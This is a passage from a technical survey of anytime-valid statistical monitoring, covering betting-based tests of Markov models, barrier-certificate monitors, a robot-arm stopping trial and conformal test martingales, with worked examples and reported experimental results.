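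The proof uses earlier theorems on e-processes, but the idea can be explained more directly. For any valid monitor, let $V$ be the highest probability, given the history so far and over all consistent systems, that the monitor will ever raise an alarm. $V$ is at most $\alpha$ at the start and equals 1 when the alarm is raised. In between, it cannot rise in expectation under any consistent system, because it is already calculated for the worst continuation. $V/\alpha$ therefore starts at 1 or less, behaves like the wealth of a gambler making fair bets, and reaches $1/\alpha$ by the time of the alarm.

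The theorem lets a designer concentrate on choosing good bets, but it is an existence result. Calculating $V$ means solving a worst-case problem over all possible futures, which is rarely practical, and many betting monitors perform poorly.

It also relies on the model being *rectangular*, meaning that the distribution chosen after one history does not restrict the choice after another. The coin that has either a 20% or an 80% chance of heads on every toss breaks this condition, because every toss must have the same bias. That is why an e-process could be useful for this coin without being a supermartingale.

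Real uncertainty is often not rectangular. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (Wang and Si, 2026) gives the example of patients whose genetic background affects many transition probabilities together. On the windy line, engineers might know that the same slip probability applies in both directions without knowing its value. Separate intervals would still permit 15% for moves to the right and 35% for moves to the left. A monitor of the rectangular model remains valid, but it cannot use a mismatch between the two directions as evidence.

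### From beliefs to fair payoffs

In practice, a monitor starts with weights $w_x$ that express how strongly it bets on each outcome, and then turns them into a fair ticket. Kurečka and colleagues compare two ways of doing this. The *scale* construction divides all the weights by their highest expected value in the permitted set:

$$e(x) = \frac{w_x}{\max_{p \in \mathcal U} \mathbb{E}_p[w]}.$$

In the *reverse information projection*, the normalised weights form a distribution $q$, $p^*$ is the permitted distribution $p$ with the smallest $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, and the bet's payoff is $q(x)/p^*(x)$. For interval models, $p^*$ is easy to compute by dividing $q$ by a common constant and moving any value outside its interval to the nearest endpoint, with the constant chosen so that the results sum to 1.

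These are the results for moves to the right in the wind when the gambler knows the real probabilities. The weights in the scale construction are the likelihood ratios against the 0.75 model.

| Ticket | Pays if the robot goes right | Pays if it slips | Growth rate | Steps to a wealth of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example from Kurečka and colleagues | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.045 | 67 |
| Scale | 1.145 | 0.181 | 0.043 | 70 |
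| Projection | 1.118 | 0.333 | 0.051 | 59 |

The difference matters more when the system behaves as the model permits. Suppose the true success probability is 0.80 and the gambler knows it. Projecting 0.80 onto the interval gives 0.80, so the ticket always pays 1 and the wealth doesn't change. The scale construction, with weights chosen as before, gives a ticket that pays 1.039 or 0.779 and loses about 2% of the wealth per step. A system may be inconsistent with the model in only a few states, and a gambler who loses wealth like this in all the others can lose the winnings from those few.

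Kurečka and colleagues also prove that, when the set is polytopic, every fair ticket has a projection ticket that pays at least as much on every outcome. The scale construction can also produce good tickets, but only with suitable weights.

### What the bets depend on

The gambler still has to learn which way to bet, and how long that takes depends on what information the gambler can base bets on. Kurečka and colleagues compare several options on a line of 13 cells, with $\alpha = 5\%$ and a robot that chooses left nine times out of ten. In the 67-step example, by contrast, the robot always went right and the gambler used one fixed ticket.

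| What the bets depend on | Steps to alarm with the best fixed parameter | Steps to alarm when learning |
|---|---|---|
| The real probabilities, known in advance | 130 | – |
| Each cell, action and next cell separately | – | 2,100 |
| The Brier score of the prediction | 650 | 1,200 |
| The coordinates of the cells | 175 | 350 |

The 130 steps are close to the number expected from the growth rates above. The best tickets grow by 0.021 per move to the left and 0.051 per move to the right, an average of 0.024 per move, which gives $\ln 20 / 0.024$, or about 124 steps.

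The monitor that bets separately on each transition takes 16 times as long because it has to estimate the wind anew in every cell. With 13 cells and two actions, there are 26 unknown probabilities, and estimating each one lowers log-wealth by roughly half the logarithm of the number of visits. After 2,100 steps, these reductions total about 50. The gambler who knows the wind has gained about 51 by then, so the monitor's log-wealth is only just above zero.

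A score-based monitor learns quickly but from less information, because it records the probability the model gave to each outcome but not which outcome occurred. On this line, the record therefore shows only which moves were slips. The robot slips on 41% of its moves, and the model permits at most 35%, so the best growth rate is 0.0077 and the alarm takes about 388 steps. Kurečka and colleagues give about 380 steps for the best bets of this kind, and the Brier score does slightly worse.

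If the robot chooses left and right equally often, the errors cancel out as described earlier, so score-based bets yield no evidence. A gambler who knows the wind and the actions still has a growth rate of 0.036, enough for an alarm after about 83 steps.

Coordinates work well because the wind always pushes towards higher-numbered cells. The monitor can therefore pool what it learns from every cell and both actions. Its weights have the form

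$$w_x = \exp(\theta_1 \ln p(x) + \theta_2\, c(x)),$$

where $p(x)$ is the model's probability of the next cell $x$ (the midpoint of its interval, if the model is robust) and $c(x)$ is the cell's coordinate. A positive $\theta_2$ bets on movement to the right.

Kurečka and colleagues' *mixture of linear monitors* divides the starting capital among 300 randomly drawn parameter vectors $\theta$, runs a separate betting monitor for each, and raises an alarm when their average wealth reaches $1/\alpha$. Over time, most of the capital ends up with the vectors that have done best, so the mixture learns without having to choose a single vector. Its log-wealth is at most $\ln 300 \approx 5.7$ lower than if all the capital had been bet using the best of the 300 vectors.

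They also prove a bound for an exact mixture, with parameters spread according to a normal distribution of variance $\sigma^2$ in each of $d$ dimensions. If no feature exceeds $B$ in size, then after $T$ steps

$$\ln W_T^{\text{mix}} \ge \ln W_T^{\theta^*} - \frac{\|\theta^*\|^2}{2\sigma^2} - d \ln(1 + 2BT\sigma) - \frac d2$$

for every fixed parameter $\theta^*$ and every sequence of observations. The loss, or *regret*, grows only logarithmically, while the wealth of a good fixed bet grows exponentially. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the mixture is eventually as fast as the best linear monitor.

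The guarantee is weak at ordinary values of $\alpha$. With two features of size at most 1, $\sigma = 1$ and 1,000 steps, the permitted loss is more than 16 units, over five times the $\ln 20 \approx 3$ needed for an alarm. The bound also compares the mixture only with other linear monitors that use the same features, and none of them will detect an error that those features do not reveal.

### Measuring predictions instead of testing them

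*Alignment Monitoring* (Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues, 2025) introduced score-based monitoring, which estimates how well a model has predicted so far instead of testing whether it is consistent with the observed transitions. "Alignment" here means agreement between a model and the system it describes. At each step, the monitor computes a score such as the *Brier score*, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and what happened. It then gives a confidence sequence for the average expected score.

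Under the 0.75 model, a clean move has a Brier score of $0.25^2 + 0.25^2 = 0.125$ and a slip has a score of 1.125. If the model is right, the average is 0.375. A robot that always goes left in the wind slips 45% of the time, which raises the average to 0.575. With the published formula and a 5% error probability, the confidence sequence should exclude 0.375 after about 280 steps. A gambler who has to learn the slip probability by the add-½ rule needs only about 50 steps.

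An average score is also hard to interpret without a comparison. A perfect model of a fair coin scores 0.5, which is worse than the wrong model of the robot would score in calm air. If the wind reverses and helps the robot move left, the average drops to 0.175, which is a better score even though the model is equally wrong.

Henzinger and colleagues therefore also propose a *differential* monitor, which tracks the difference in score between the model and a reference model. It can remove the blind spot, but only if the operator anticipates the wind and supplies a reference model that includes it. When the robot chooses left and right equally often, the model's average score is 0.375 with or without wind. The reference model scores 0.295 in the wind. The difference of 0.08 is the same for both actions, so it does not cancel out.

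In experiments on eight standard Markov chains, Henzinger and colleagues compared altered models with several references in runs of 1,000 steps. When they inverted the transition probabilities, so that rare transitions became common, the monitor selected the reference after an average of 29 to 78 observations. With mild random noise, it took between 63 and 562 observations to reach a decision, and in 4 of 32 comparisons it reached none by the end of the run.

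A further version gives more weight to the states and transitions that matter for a particular purpose. In one example, the model contains a group of safe states that the system can never leave, and the modelled chance of remaining safe is 0.9. The real system can leave the group, and its chance of remaining safe is zero. An unexpected transition undermines the safety claim if it leaves the group, but not if it stays within it. The weighted monitor detects the error sooner than the unweighted one.

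### The cost of many states

Sethi, Sagar and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Sequential Testing with Markovian Data*, test whether a chain belongs to a whole set of transition matrices, which need not be rectangular. They prove that no valid test that is sure to detect the alternative eventually can have an expected detection time below

$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{\inf_{P} D(Q, P)} - \text{a constant},$$

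where $P$ ranges over the permitted matrices and the constant does not depend on $\alpha$. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, their own test attains the first term. The result requires the real chain to be ergodic, which roughly means that it keeps returning to every state without a fixed rhythm. A robot that falls off a ledge and stays there is not ergodic.

Their test compares the observed transition frequencies with the closest permitted matrix. With $m$ states and $N_x$ departures from state $x$, it raises an alarm when the accumulated divergence reaches

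$$\ln\tfrac1\alpha + (m-1)\sum_x \left[1 + \ln\left(1 + \tfrac{N_x}{m-1}\right)\right].$$

At ordinary values of $\alpha$, the second term dominates. With 13 states it is 156 before the first observation, while $\ln 20$ is about 3. If we record only the cells of the robot that goes left nine times out of ten, the leading term of the lower bound is 147 steps, but the divergence takes about 50,000 steps to catch up with the threshold.

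Sethi and colleagues saw the same effect in their experiments. With $\alpha = 5\%$, the average time to an alarm was 666 steps for 32 states, 2,517 for 64 and 9,701 for 128, so it roughly quadrupled each time the number of states doubled. At 64 states, reducing $\alpha$ from 10% to 1% added only about 500 steps. The threshold also appears to be much higher than validity requires. In a five-state example, they saw no false alarms and estimated the probability of one at about $10^{-30}$. The estimate comes from reweighting runs of one wrong chain, so it may miss other ways a false alarm could occur.

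The test can still check structural assumptions that the other methods do not address. Sethi and colleagues applied it to Mountain Car, a standard simulation of an underpowered car in a valley, after dividing the car's positions and speeds into an 8 × 8 grid. The test rejected the null hypothesis that the transition probabilities are linear in a small set of features, with three, five and seven features. These rejections are unsurprising, because the features were bell curves over a simple numbering of the state–action pairs. Another problem is that the sequence of grid cells is generally not a Markov chain, because where the car is within a cell affects where it goes next.

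### A comparison on 925 cases

Kurečka and colleagues ran the largest comparison of these monitors. They took 18 Markov chains from a standard collection, including communication protocols and a simulated die, and altered the models in nine ways. Some changes made likely transitions even likelier, and others swapped the probabilities of the most and least likely ones. They also included five windy gridworlds whose models contained no wind. They tested both single models and robust models with bands of 5% or 10%, for a total of 925 cases. Each case had 300 runs of 10,000 steps, with $\alpha = 5\%$.

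In 148 of the cases there was nothing to detect, because either the model was undamaged or the real system lay within the robust model. The false-alarm rate stayed below 5% in all 148 cases.

To measure missed detections, Kurečka and colleagues used the 210,221 runs in which an *oracle* had raised an alarm. The oracle is a betting monitor that knows the real transition probabilities. The shares of these runs that the other monitors missed were:

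| Monitor | Undetected runs |
|---|---|
| Mixture of linear monitors | 5.0% |
| Score-based | 15.8% |
| Separate bets on each transition | 21.5% |

The mixture used only the model's predicted probabilities as features here. It raised the alarm earlier than the score-based monitor in 35.3% of the runs and later in 11.6%, and most of the rest were ties. Betting on each transition separately worked well for small systems that often return to the same states. Kurečka and colleagues adapted both competing methods to robust models, so the table does not compare the original methods exactly as published.

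These percentages exclude runs in which the oracle, a monitor given the true dynamics, raised no alarm within 10,000 steps. This happened in about a tenth of the 233,100 runs with a real error (from 777 cases), because the error was too small or the system too rarely visited the states where it mattered.

The mixture performed about the same with the scale construction as with the projection, because its weights were flexible enough to work with either. The score-based monitor raised an alarm earlier with the projection in 77.2% of the runs and later in 5.0%, but it made detections in more runs with the scale construction.

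On the gridworlds, features mattered much more. A mixture that used coordinates detected the disturbance in nearly twice as many runs as the one without them, 3.0 times as many as the score-based monitor, and 5.6 times as many as separate bets on each transition. The test by Sethi and colleagues did not detect it in any run. However, the experimenters knew that the disturbance was a steady wind in one direction, which is the sort of error that coordinates reveal. Someone monitoring a real robot has to guess which features the next fault will affect, or divide the capital among several guesses.

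The mixture is fast enough to be practical. In the slowest environment, which had up to 125 possible next states, it took 6.5 milliseconds per step on one processor core. Computing time depends on the number of possible next states rather than the total number of states, which reached 18 million in the largest model.

### Using an alarm, and neural world models

Wang and Si build a test of this kind into the controller. The controller follows the policy that is best under the worst permitted model, and tests whether the transitions fit that model. If the test rejects the model, the controller switches to a learning algorithm for the rest of the current stage. Later stages are longer and have a lower false-alarm probability, so unnecessary switches become rare. Wang and Si prove that the expected total reward never falls more than a fixed amount below the total implied by the guaranteed long-run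 average. With continual learning alone, the shortfall typically grows with the square root of time. They assume that the real transition probabilities never change.

Neural networks can already choose the bets in these tests. Fields and colleagues suggest estimating the alternative with recurrent networks, and Kurečka and colleagues allow a network to supply the weights. A badly trained network would produce poor bets, but it could not increase the false-alarm probability.

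None of these papers reports a trial on a neural *world model*, a network that learns to predict an agent's surroundings. The experiments used finite chains, gridworlds and the coarse grid for Mountain Car. Kurečka and colleagues mention a possible next step, Dreamer, a reinforcement-learning system whose world model compresses observations into partly discrete codes and predicts future codes. A monitor could bet on the next code, but the operator would still have to decide how much error to permit around each prediction. With a table of transitions, the counts provide confidence intervals. A neural network can make a very confident prediction about a situation it has never seen, and there are no counts to indicate how far to trust it.

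## Testing a safety condition instead of the whole model

A test of the transitions raises an alarm even when the wind reverses and pushes the robot towards safety. An operator can avoid such alarms by testing only the property of the model that the safety proof relies on.

In many proofs this property is a *supermartingale certificate*, a function $f$ of the state whose expected value must not rise, or must fall at a set rate:

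$$\mathbb{E}\left[f(X_{t+1}) \mid X_t = x\right] \le f(x) + l(x),$$

where $l$ is the allowed change, usually zero or negative. If $f$ cannot go below zero and must fall by at least a fixed amount per step on average until the system reaches its target, then the system is certain to get there. The hill robot's remaining distance is a certificate of this kind. A *barrier certificate* $B$ proves safety instead. It is never negative, it is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and its expected value does not rise. The chance of ever entering an unsafe state from $x_0$ is then at most $B(x_0)$. This is Ville's inequality again, because $B(X_t)/B(x_0)$ is a test supermartingale, and entering an unsafe state takes it to $1/B(x_0)$ or more.

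For the robot that always chooses left on the 13-cell line, one barrier certificate is the modelled risk of the drop from each cell:

$$B(x) = \frac{3^{x-1} - 1}{3^{12} - 1}.$$

In still air, the certificate's expected value stays the same from step to step, and its value at cell 7 is 1/730, the risk calculated earlier. In the wind, a step from cell 7 raises the value by 53% on average, so the proof fails. If the wind reverses, the same step lowers it by 53% on average, so the certificate still holds, and a test of it has at most a 5% chance of ever raising an alarm.

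### From increments to bets

A bet against a certificate multiplies the wealth by

$$1 + \lambda\,[f(X_{t+1}) - f(X_t) - l(X_t)],$$

with a stake $\lambda \ge 0$ that the gambler chooses before seeing the next state. If the certificate holds, the bracket is zero or negative on average, so the wealth cannot rise in expectation. But if $f$ drops far enough in a single step, the factor becomes negative, and Ville's inequality no longer applies. The gambler therefore has to know in advance how far $f$ could drop.

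A nonnegative barrier can fall by at most its current value, so any stake up to $1/B(x)$ keeps each factor nonnegative. Cao and colleagues cap the stake at $1/B(x)$ and give their neural barriers a final layer that outputs only positive numbers, so this holds however badly the network has learned the barrier.

On the windy line, staking the full $1/B(x)$ makes the wealth equal to $B(x_t)/B(x_0)$, so it roughly triples with each step to the right and falls to about a third with each step to the left. The wealth passes 20 when the robot first reaches cell 10, three cells from the drop. The robot has a 3.7% chance of reaching that cell before safety in still air and a 46% chance in the wind, and the alarm always comes before a fall. In the long run, however, the full stake loses wealth even in the wind, because most steps still go left.

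Staking 40% of the maximum gives payoffs of about 1.8 and 0.733, the same as those of the best ticket against the 0.75 model. The wealth takes about 32 steps to reach 20, but the robot's trip in the wind lasts only about that long on average, so many trips will end before there is enough evidence. Carrying the wealth over to the next trip would be valid and would help, as long as the operator accepts one 5% limit for all trips together.

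### The hill in numbers

Giacobbe and colleagues divide each increment by a bound on the possible loss. If $\bar L_n$ is at least the allowed change and the monitor knows before the step that the increment beyond $\bar L_n$ cannot be below $-B_n$, the score is

$$W_n = \frac{f(X_{n+1}) - f(X_n) - \bar L_n}{B_n} \ge -1.$$

Any stake between 0 and 1 then keeps the wealth nonnegative. (Here $B_n$ is a loss bound, not a barrier.)

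Their hill robot starts at a distance of 10 from the target and stops when it is within 1. The slope lies between distances 7 and 3 and is steepest at 5. The allowed change is −0.005 per step. Since a forward step covers 0.01, a loss bound of 0.02 is more than enough. The score is then −1/4 for a forward step and 3/4 for a slip, so its expected value is the slip probability minus 1/4.

These bounds use knowledge of the robot's step length. Someone who knew only that the distance cannot be negative, and that it should not grow on average, would have to use $\bar L_n = 0$ and $B_n = f(X_n)$. The expected score would then be positive only where the robot slips more than half the time. In the strongest disturbance that Giacobbe and colleagues tested, the slip probability peaks at exactly one half, so a monitor with these looser bounds would gather no evidence of the violation, even though the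 bounds are valid.

With the better bounds, if the slip probability at the steepest point is one half, log-wealth can grow there at a rate of 0.136 per step, enough for an alarm in about 22 steps. The mildest disturbance raises the slip probability there from 25% to only 31%. The robot then spends about 920 steps on the slope, and a gambler who knew the exact slip probability at every position could expect to gain about 3.3 in log-wealth over the whole slope. An alarm requires 3.0, so a monitor that has to learn these probabilities as it runs will often miss this disturbance.

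### Learning where the condition fails

To choose a stake, the monitor estimates the next score from past ones. Giacobbe and colleagues compare three ways of weighting past scores: equally, with more weight on recent scores, or with more weight on scores from states near the current state.

The best scale for recency or nearness isn't known in advance, so they divide the capital among bettors with five different scales. They also hold some capital back and fund a new group of bettors every 256 observations, so that losses during a long quiet period don't reduce every bettor's capital. The late groups start with little capital. In the control experiments, the tenth group received 1/110 of the initial capital, so to raise an alarm by itself it had to gain an extra $\ln 110 \approx 4.7$ in log-wealth, plus up to $\ln 5 \approx 1.6$ for the split between scales.

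The table gives the number of runs, out of 50, that had an alarm for three simulated control systems. Brackets show the median delay in observations where at least half the runs had an alarm.

| Change to the system | Steps that violate the condition | Equal weights | Recent scores | Nearby states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building, heating 8% weaker | 25% | 0 | 0 | 50 (3,043) |
| Building, heating 12% weaker | 38% | 0 | 0 | 50 (732) |
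| Tanks, inflow bursts on 45% of steps | 11% | 0 | 0 | 34 (28,507) |
| Linear controller, feedback 5% weaker | 100% | 19 | 12 | 16 |
| Linear controller, feedback 20% weaker | 100% | 50 (2,241) | 50 (1,349) | 50 (2,264) |

In the building, the condition fails at some temperatures and holds by a comfortable margin at others, so the average score over a whole run is negative. A bettor who weights all scores equally therefore sees no reason to bet, while one who looks up what happened at similar temperatures bets only where the condition fails.

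The linear controller violates the condition everywhere, so location does not help detect the violation. When feedback is 5% weaker, the expected score is a quarter of its value when feedback is 20% weaker. The time to an alarm grows roughly with the inverse square of the expected score, which would put the typical delay near 36,000 observations, longer than the runs, which ended after 32,768.

Across all 18 disturbed control settings, the nearby-state monitor raised an alarm in 83.8% of runs, compared with 29.7% for equal weights and 28.2% for recent scores. On learned neural certificates, when the condition was only that the certificate should not rise on average, it raised an alarm in 43.1% of runs, compared with about 11% for each of the other two. The certificate results are harder to interpret because Giacobbe and colleagues slowed the simulated systems down to get longer runs and did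 not verify that the certificates still held afterwards, even without a disturbance. An alarm may therefore be correct for reasons unrelated to the fault they introduced.

The false-alarm guarantee covers alarms raised before the first violation. After a single violating step, however slight, the hypothesis under test is false, so the guarantee does not apply to later alarms.

### An adaptive bet and a moving threshold

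Cao and colleagues choose the stake from recent changes in the barrier. They keep a running sum $S_t$ of the increments and another, $Q_t$, of their squares, shrinking both sums by 8% before adding each new observation. They stake $S_t/Q_t$, subject to the cap, or nothing if $S_t$ is negative. Without the shrinking, $S_t$ would equal $B(x_t) - B(x_0)$, so a barrier that had first fallen a long way could climb for many steps before the gambler placed a bet.

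They also let the alarm threshold vary over an episode of at most $K$ steps:

$$M_t \ge \frac{a^{K-t}}{\alpha}.$$

With $a > 1$, the threshold starts high and falls to $1/\alpha$ at the end. The false-alarm probability up to step $t$ is at most $\alpha\,a^{-(K-t)}$, which is below $\alpha$ until the last step. However, no alarm can come earlier than it would under the constant threshold. With $a < 1$, the threshold starts below $1/\alpha$ and rises to it, which raises the bound for the whole episode to $\alpha\,a^{-(K-1)}$.

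Cao and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of 400 steps from each of 1,000 starting states, at $\alpha = 5\%$. On two systems with valid barriers, the adaptive bet under a constant threshold gave false alarms in at most 0.9% of the runs from any starting state, and the full stake of $1/B(x)$ gave them in at most 4.8%.

A further experiment added a random push to one of these systems, an oscillator, from step 100 onwards, which made its barrier invalid. The adaptive bet's alarm rate exceeded 5% from 82% of the starting states, compared with 18% for the full stake. The barrier tends to fall during the quiet first 100 steps, so the full stake loses wealth throughout that time, while the adaptive gambler mostly doesn't bet. The full stake still did better from the starting states with the lowest barrier values, where it raised an alarm in up to 100% of runs. As on the windy line, a tiny $B(x_0)$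 makes the ratio $B(x_t)/B(x_0)$ very sensitive.

### Stopping a robot arm

The most realistic trial used $\pi_{0.5}$, a *vision-language-action* policy (a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot commands). The policy controlled a simulated arm in three household tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate. Cao and colleagues trained one barrier per task on 20 fault-free runs and defined "unsafe" as leaving a box-shaped workspace. They then introduced faults in 180 runs by rotating the arm's commands, adding a dead zone or pushing the hand with a constant force. After an alarm, the arm braked and stayed where it was.

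| 180 faulty runs | No stop | Stop at the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Left the workspace | 83 | 19 |
| Completed the task | 12 | 10 |

The monitor raised an alarm in 137 of the faulty runs and in none of the 30 fault-free ones. When an alarm came before the arm left the workspace, the median warning was 52 steps, or 2.6 seconds. Most of the failures were fast, and in some runs the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before the wealth could build up.

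The nominal level was $\alpha = 10\%$, but the experiment's threshold rose from about 3.7 to 10, which bounds the false-alarm rate at only 27%. A constant threshold of 3.7 would have the same bound and never raise an alarm later than the rising one. With a constant threshold of 10, which does guarantee 10%, 40 of the 180 runs left the workspace, compared with 19 under the rising threshold, so much of the benefit came from accepting more false alarms. The 30 fault-free runs raised no alarms, which is encouraging, but a true false-alarm rate of 5% would produce the same result about one time in five. The barrier also took 134 coordinates from the simulator as input, including the exact positions of the objects. A real robot would have to estimate these.

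### Lapsed proofs and real danger

The oscillator stayed in the safe set in every run with the added push, but the monitor still raised an alarm in 47% of them, using a threshold that started high and then decreased. Those alarms were correct because the barrier condition had failed. Similarly, the robot arm stayed in its workspace in all 30 runs with a constant push of 10 newtons, and the monitor raised an alarm in 15. Testing a certificate avoids alarms about model errors that do not affect the safety proof, but it can still raise alarms when the proof fails and the system remains safe.

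A run can also become unsafe without raising an alarm first. A valid barrier with $B(x_0) = 0.1$ allows up to one run in ten to end in an unsafe state, so a run that does so by chance is not evidence against the certificate. When the certificate is invalid, the evidence may accumulate too slowly to prevent harm. In another simulation by Cao and colleagues, with a learned controller and an invalid barrier, 43% of runs left the safe set, and stopping at the alarm reduced this only to 23%.

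The certificate has to hold everywhere the proof needs it, but the monitor has data only from the states the system has visited. The hill robot walks about 600 steps on flat ground before it reaches the slope, and data from those steps can't show that the slope has iced over. A controller that always takes the same route could run for years without an alarm while the condition fails one metre to the side of it.

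Tests of the transitions also depend on which states the robot visits, but they can sometimes give an earlier warning. Suppose the certificate requires the hill robot to gain only 0.002 per step, and worn wheels raise its slip probability from 25% to 35% everywhere. The robot still gains 0.003 per step on the flat, so the condition holds there and a certificate test can't detect the problem until the robot is on the slope. A transition test could detect the extra slips on the flat. The slack in the condition lets a certificate test tolerate harmless errors, but it also hides errors that may become harmful later.

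A certificate test evaluates one function per step and requires no transition probabilities, so it works for systems whose dynamics nobody can write down.

### Collecting evidence that a margin is safe

The absence of an alarm does not show that a condition holds, because the monitor may just lack evidence. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) instead makes the *unsafe* case the null hypothesis.

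The setting is a safety filter that adjusts a robot's commands so that its predicted clearance from obstacles does not shrink too quickly. Because the model behind this prediction is imperfect, the filter subtracts a *robustness margin* $c$ from the predicted clearance. A large margin makes the robot slow and conservative, while a small one may not cover the model's error. The null hypothesis is that the margin is too small, meaning that at every step the error exceeds $c$ with probability at least $\alpha$, given the past. The tolerated rate at which the error exceeds the margin is $\alpha$, and $\delta$ separately limits the chance of a false certificate.

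In their example, $\alpha = 10\%$, and the gambler's wealth grows by 5% at each step where the margin is large enough and falls by 45% otherwise. After 62 good steps in a row, the wealth passes 20, which certifies the margin at $\delta = 5\%$. Each failure cancels the gains from about 12 good steps.

The null hypothesis is that the risk was at least $\alpha$ at *every* step, so rejecting it certifies only that the risk was below $\alpha$ at some unknown past step. Similarly, an alarm from the other monitors shows only that the condition failed at some point, not that it is failing now. To use the margin for the next step, Trakas and colleagues assume a known limit on how much the risk can rise as the robot moves and the disturbances change. They accept a certified margin only while this possible rise fits within a buffer, and otherwise return to a large margin that they assume is always safe.

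The benefit depends mostly on that limit. In a simulated maze with an accepted risk of 30% per step, the tightest limit reduced the average margin to 52% of the fallback margin and the journey time from 54.4 to 51.3 seconds. The crudest limit left the margin at 97% of the fallback and saved no time. In 200 runs per setting, the risk never rose above 30% while a certified margin was in use, and at most 2.5% of runs contained a false certificate, well below the permitted 20%.

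A 30% risk per step is large, even though exceeding the margin does not necessarily cause a collision. Trakas and colleagues also derive a bound on the probability that the robot ever leaves the safe set. With these settings, this bound reaches 100% just five steps after the earliest possible certificate.

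## Conformal test martingales and the hypothesis of exchangeability

The bets described so far require knowing in advance either the next-state probabilities or a limit on how far a certificate can fall. Many learned dynamics models supply neither. They output a single predicted state, and the expected size of their errors is unknown. A monitor can still check whether the latest errors look like the earlier ones, using the null hypothesis that the errors are exchangeable. In 2003, Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman introduced the *conformal test martingale*, a way of betting against this hypothesis.

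### From scores to p-values

A *nonconformity score* measures how unusual an observation looks. A common choice is the absolute prediction error. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, call the choice of score the most important decision in using conformal prediction, and the choice matters just as much for monitoring.

Suppose a robot's first four errors are 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 centimetres. The *conformal p-value* of the $n$-th score $\alpha_n$ is its rank among the first $n$ scores, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

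$$p_n = \frac{\#\{i \le n : \alpha_i > \alpha_n\} + \theta_n\,\#\{i \le n : \alpha_i = \alpha_n\}}{n}.$$

Here $\theta_n$ is a fresh random number, uniform between 0 and 1. The second count includes the new score itself, so it is at least 1.

| Step | Score | Larger scores so far | Possible p-values | p-value if $\theta_n = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.25 |
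| 3 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.667 to 1 | 0.833 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 to 0.25 | 0.125 |

A small p-value means an unusually large error. The first p-value is purely random, because there is nothing to compare the first score with. If the fifth error is 0.5 again, one earlier score is larger and two scores, including the new one, equal 0.5, so $p_5$ lies between 0.2 and 0.6. Such ties are rare for errors measured in centimetres but constant in a record of slips, where every score is 0 or 1.

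The score has to treat all observations alike. Suppose engineers train a network on the first 1,000 transitions and then compare its errors on new transitions with its errors on those 1,000. The network fits its training data better than new data, so the new errors look large even if nothing has changed. The original method avoids this by rescoring every observation at each step with a rule that ignores their order. *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (Volkhonskiy, Burnaev and colleagues, 2017) uses a version that requires less computation, scoring every observation against a fixed, separate training set. This version suits a dynamics model that is already trained.

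### Why the p-values are uniform

Suppose the four scores come from an exchangeable sequence, and we know their values but not their order. All 24 orders are equally likely, so each value has a 1 in 4 chance of being last. Therefore $p_4$ falls in each quarter of the interval from 0 to 1 with probability 1/4, and $\theta_4$ spreads it evenly within the quarter, so $p_4$ is uniform on the whole interval. This also holds with ties. If $m$ of $n$ scores are equal and $k$ are larger, the newest score is one of the $m$ with probability $m/n$, and $\theta_n$ then spreads the p-value evenly over an interval of that length, from $k/n$ to $(k+m)/n$.

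The p-values are also independent, even though they all compare the same scores. Suppose we know the first $n$ scores but not their order, along with everything that happened afterwards. Every order of those scores is still equally likely, so $p_n$ is still uniform. The later p-values depend on the first $n$ scores only through the unordered collection, because a score's rank does not depend on the order in which the other scores arrived. So $p_n$ is independent of all later p-values, and since this holds for every $n$, the p-values are all independent.

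The proof needs only exchangeability, whatever the size or distribution of the errors. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) questions this premise for learners that produce their own scores. An infinite exchangeable sequence is almost the same as independent draws from one distribution. By de Finetti's theorem, it is a mixture of such sequences, like the slips in a wind whose strength differs from day to day.

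Because the test assumes only exchangeability, a model that was wrong from the first step can pass it. An operator can avoid this by starting the sequence with errors from a period when the model worked well.

### Turning p-values into wealth

Since the p-values are uniform under the null hypothesis, the fair payoffs are again the nonnegative functions $f$ with $\int_0^1 f(p)\,dp = 1$. The gambler may choose a new function at each step based on the earlier p-values, and the wealth $S_n = f_1(p_1) \times \dots \times f_n(p_n)$ is a conformal test martingale. The alarm threshold for $\alpha = 5\%$ is still 20.

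The oldest choice is the *power bet*, $f(p) = \varepsilon p^{\varepsilon - 1}$, with $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, it multiplies the gambler's wealth by $0.5/\sqrt{p}$ at each step. The fourth error has $p = 0.125$, which gives a factor of about 1.41. The earlier factors were 0.71, 1 and 0.55, so the gambler has 0.55 after four steps. With this $\varepsilon$, wealth grows only when $p$ is below 0.25, and under the null hypothesis log-wealth falls by an average of 0.19 per step.

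A smaller $\varepsilon$ makes the bet riskier. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a p-value of 0.001 multiplies the capital by 50 instead of 16, but a p-value of 0.125 multiplies it by only 0.65. The *simple mixture* spreads the starting capital evenly over all values of $\varepsilon$, so the gambler doesn't have to choose one. Like its components, it gains capital only when there is an excess of small p-values, which means that errors have grown.

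Fedorova, Gammerman and colleagues (2012), in *Plug-in martingales for testing exchangeability on-line*, also consider errors that shrink. They describe data in which the noise falls over time, so that the p-values gather near 1. A robot that moves from gravel to a smooth floor could produce such data, and every power bet would lose capital on it. Fedorova and colleagues propose applying the plug-in method to the p-values, which means estimating the density of those seen so far and using the estimate as the next betting function. This method can exploit a peak anywhere between 0 and 1. They prove that its long-run growth rate is at least that of any fixed, positive and continuous betting function if the p-values settle into a stable distribution and the estimate converges to it.

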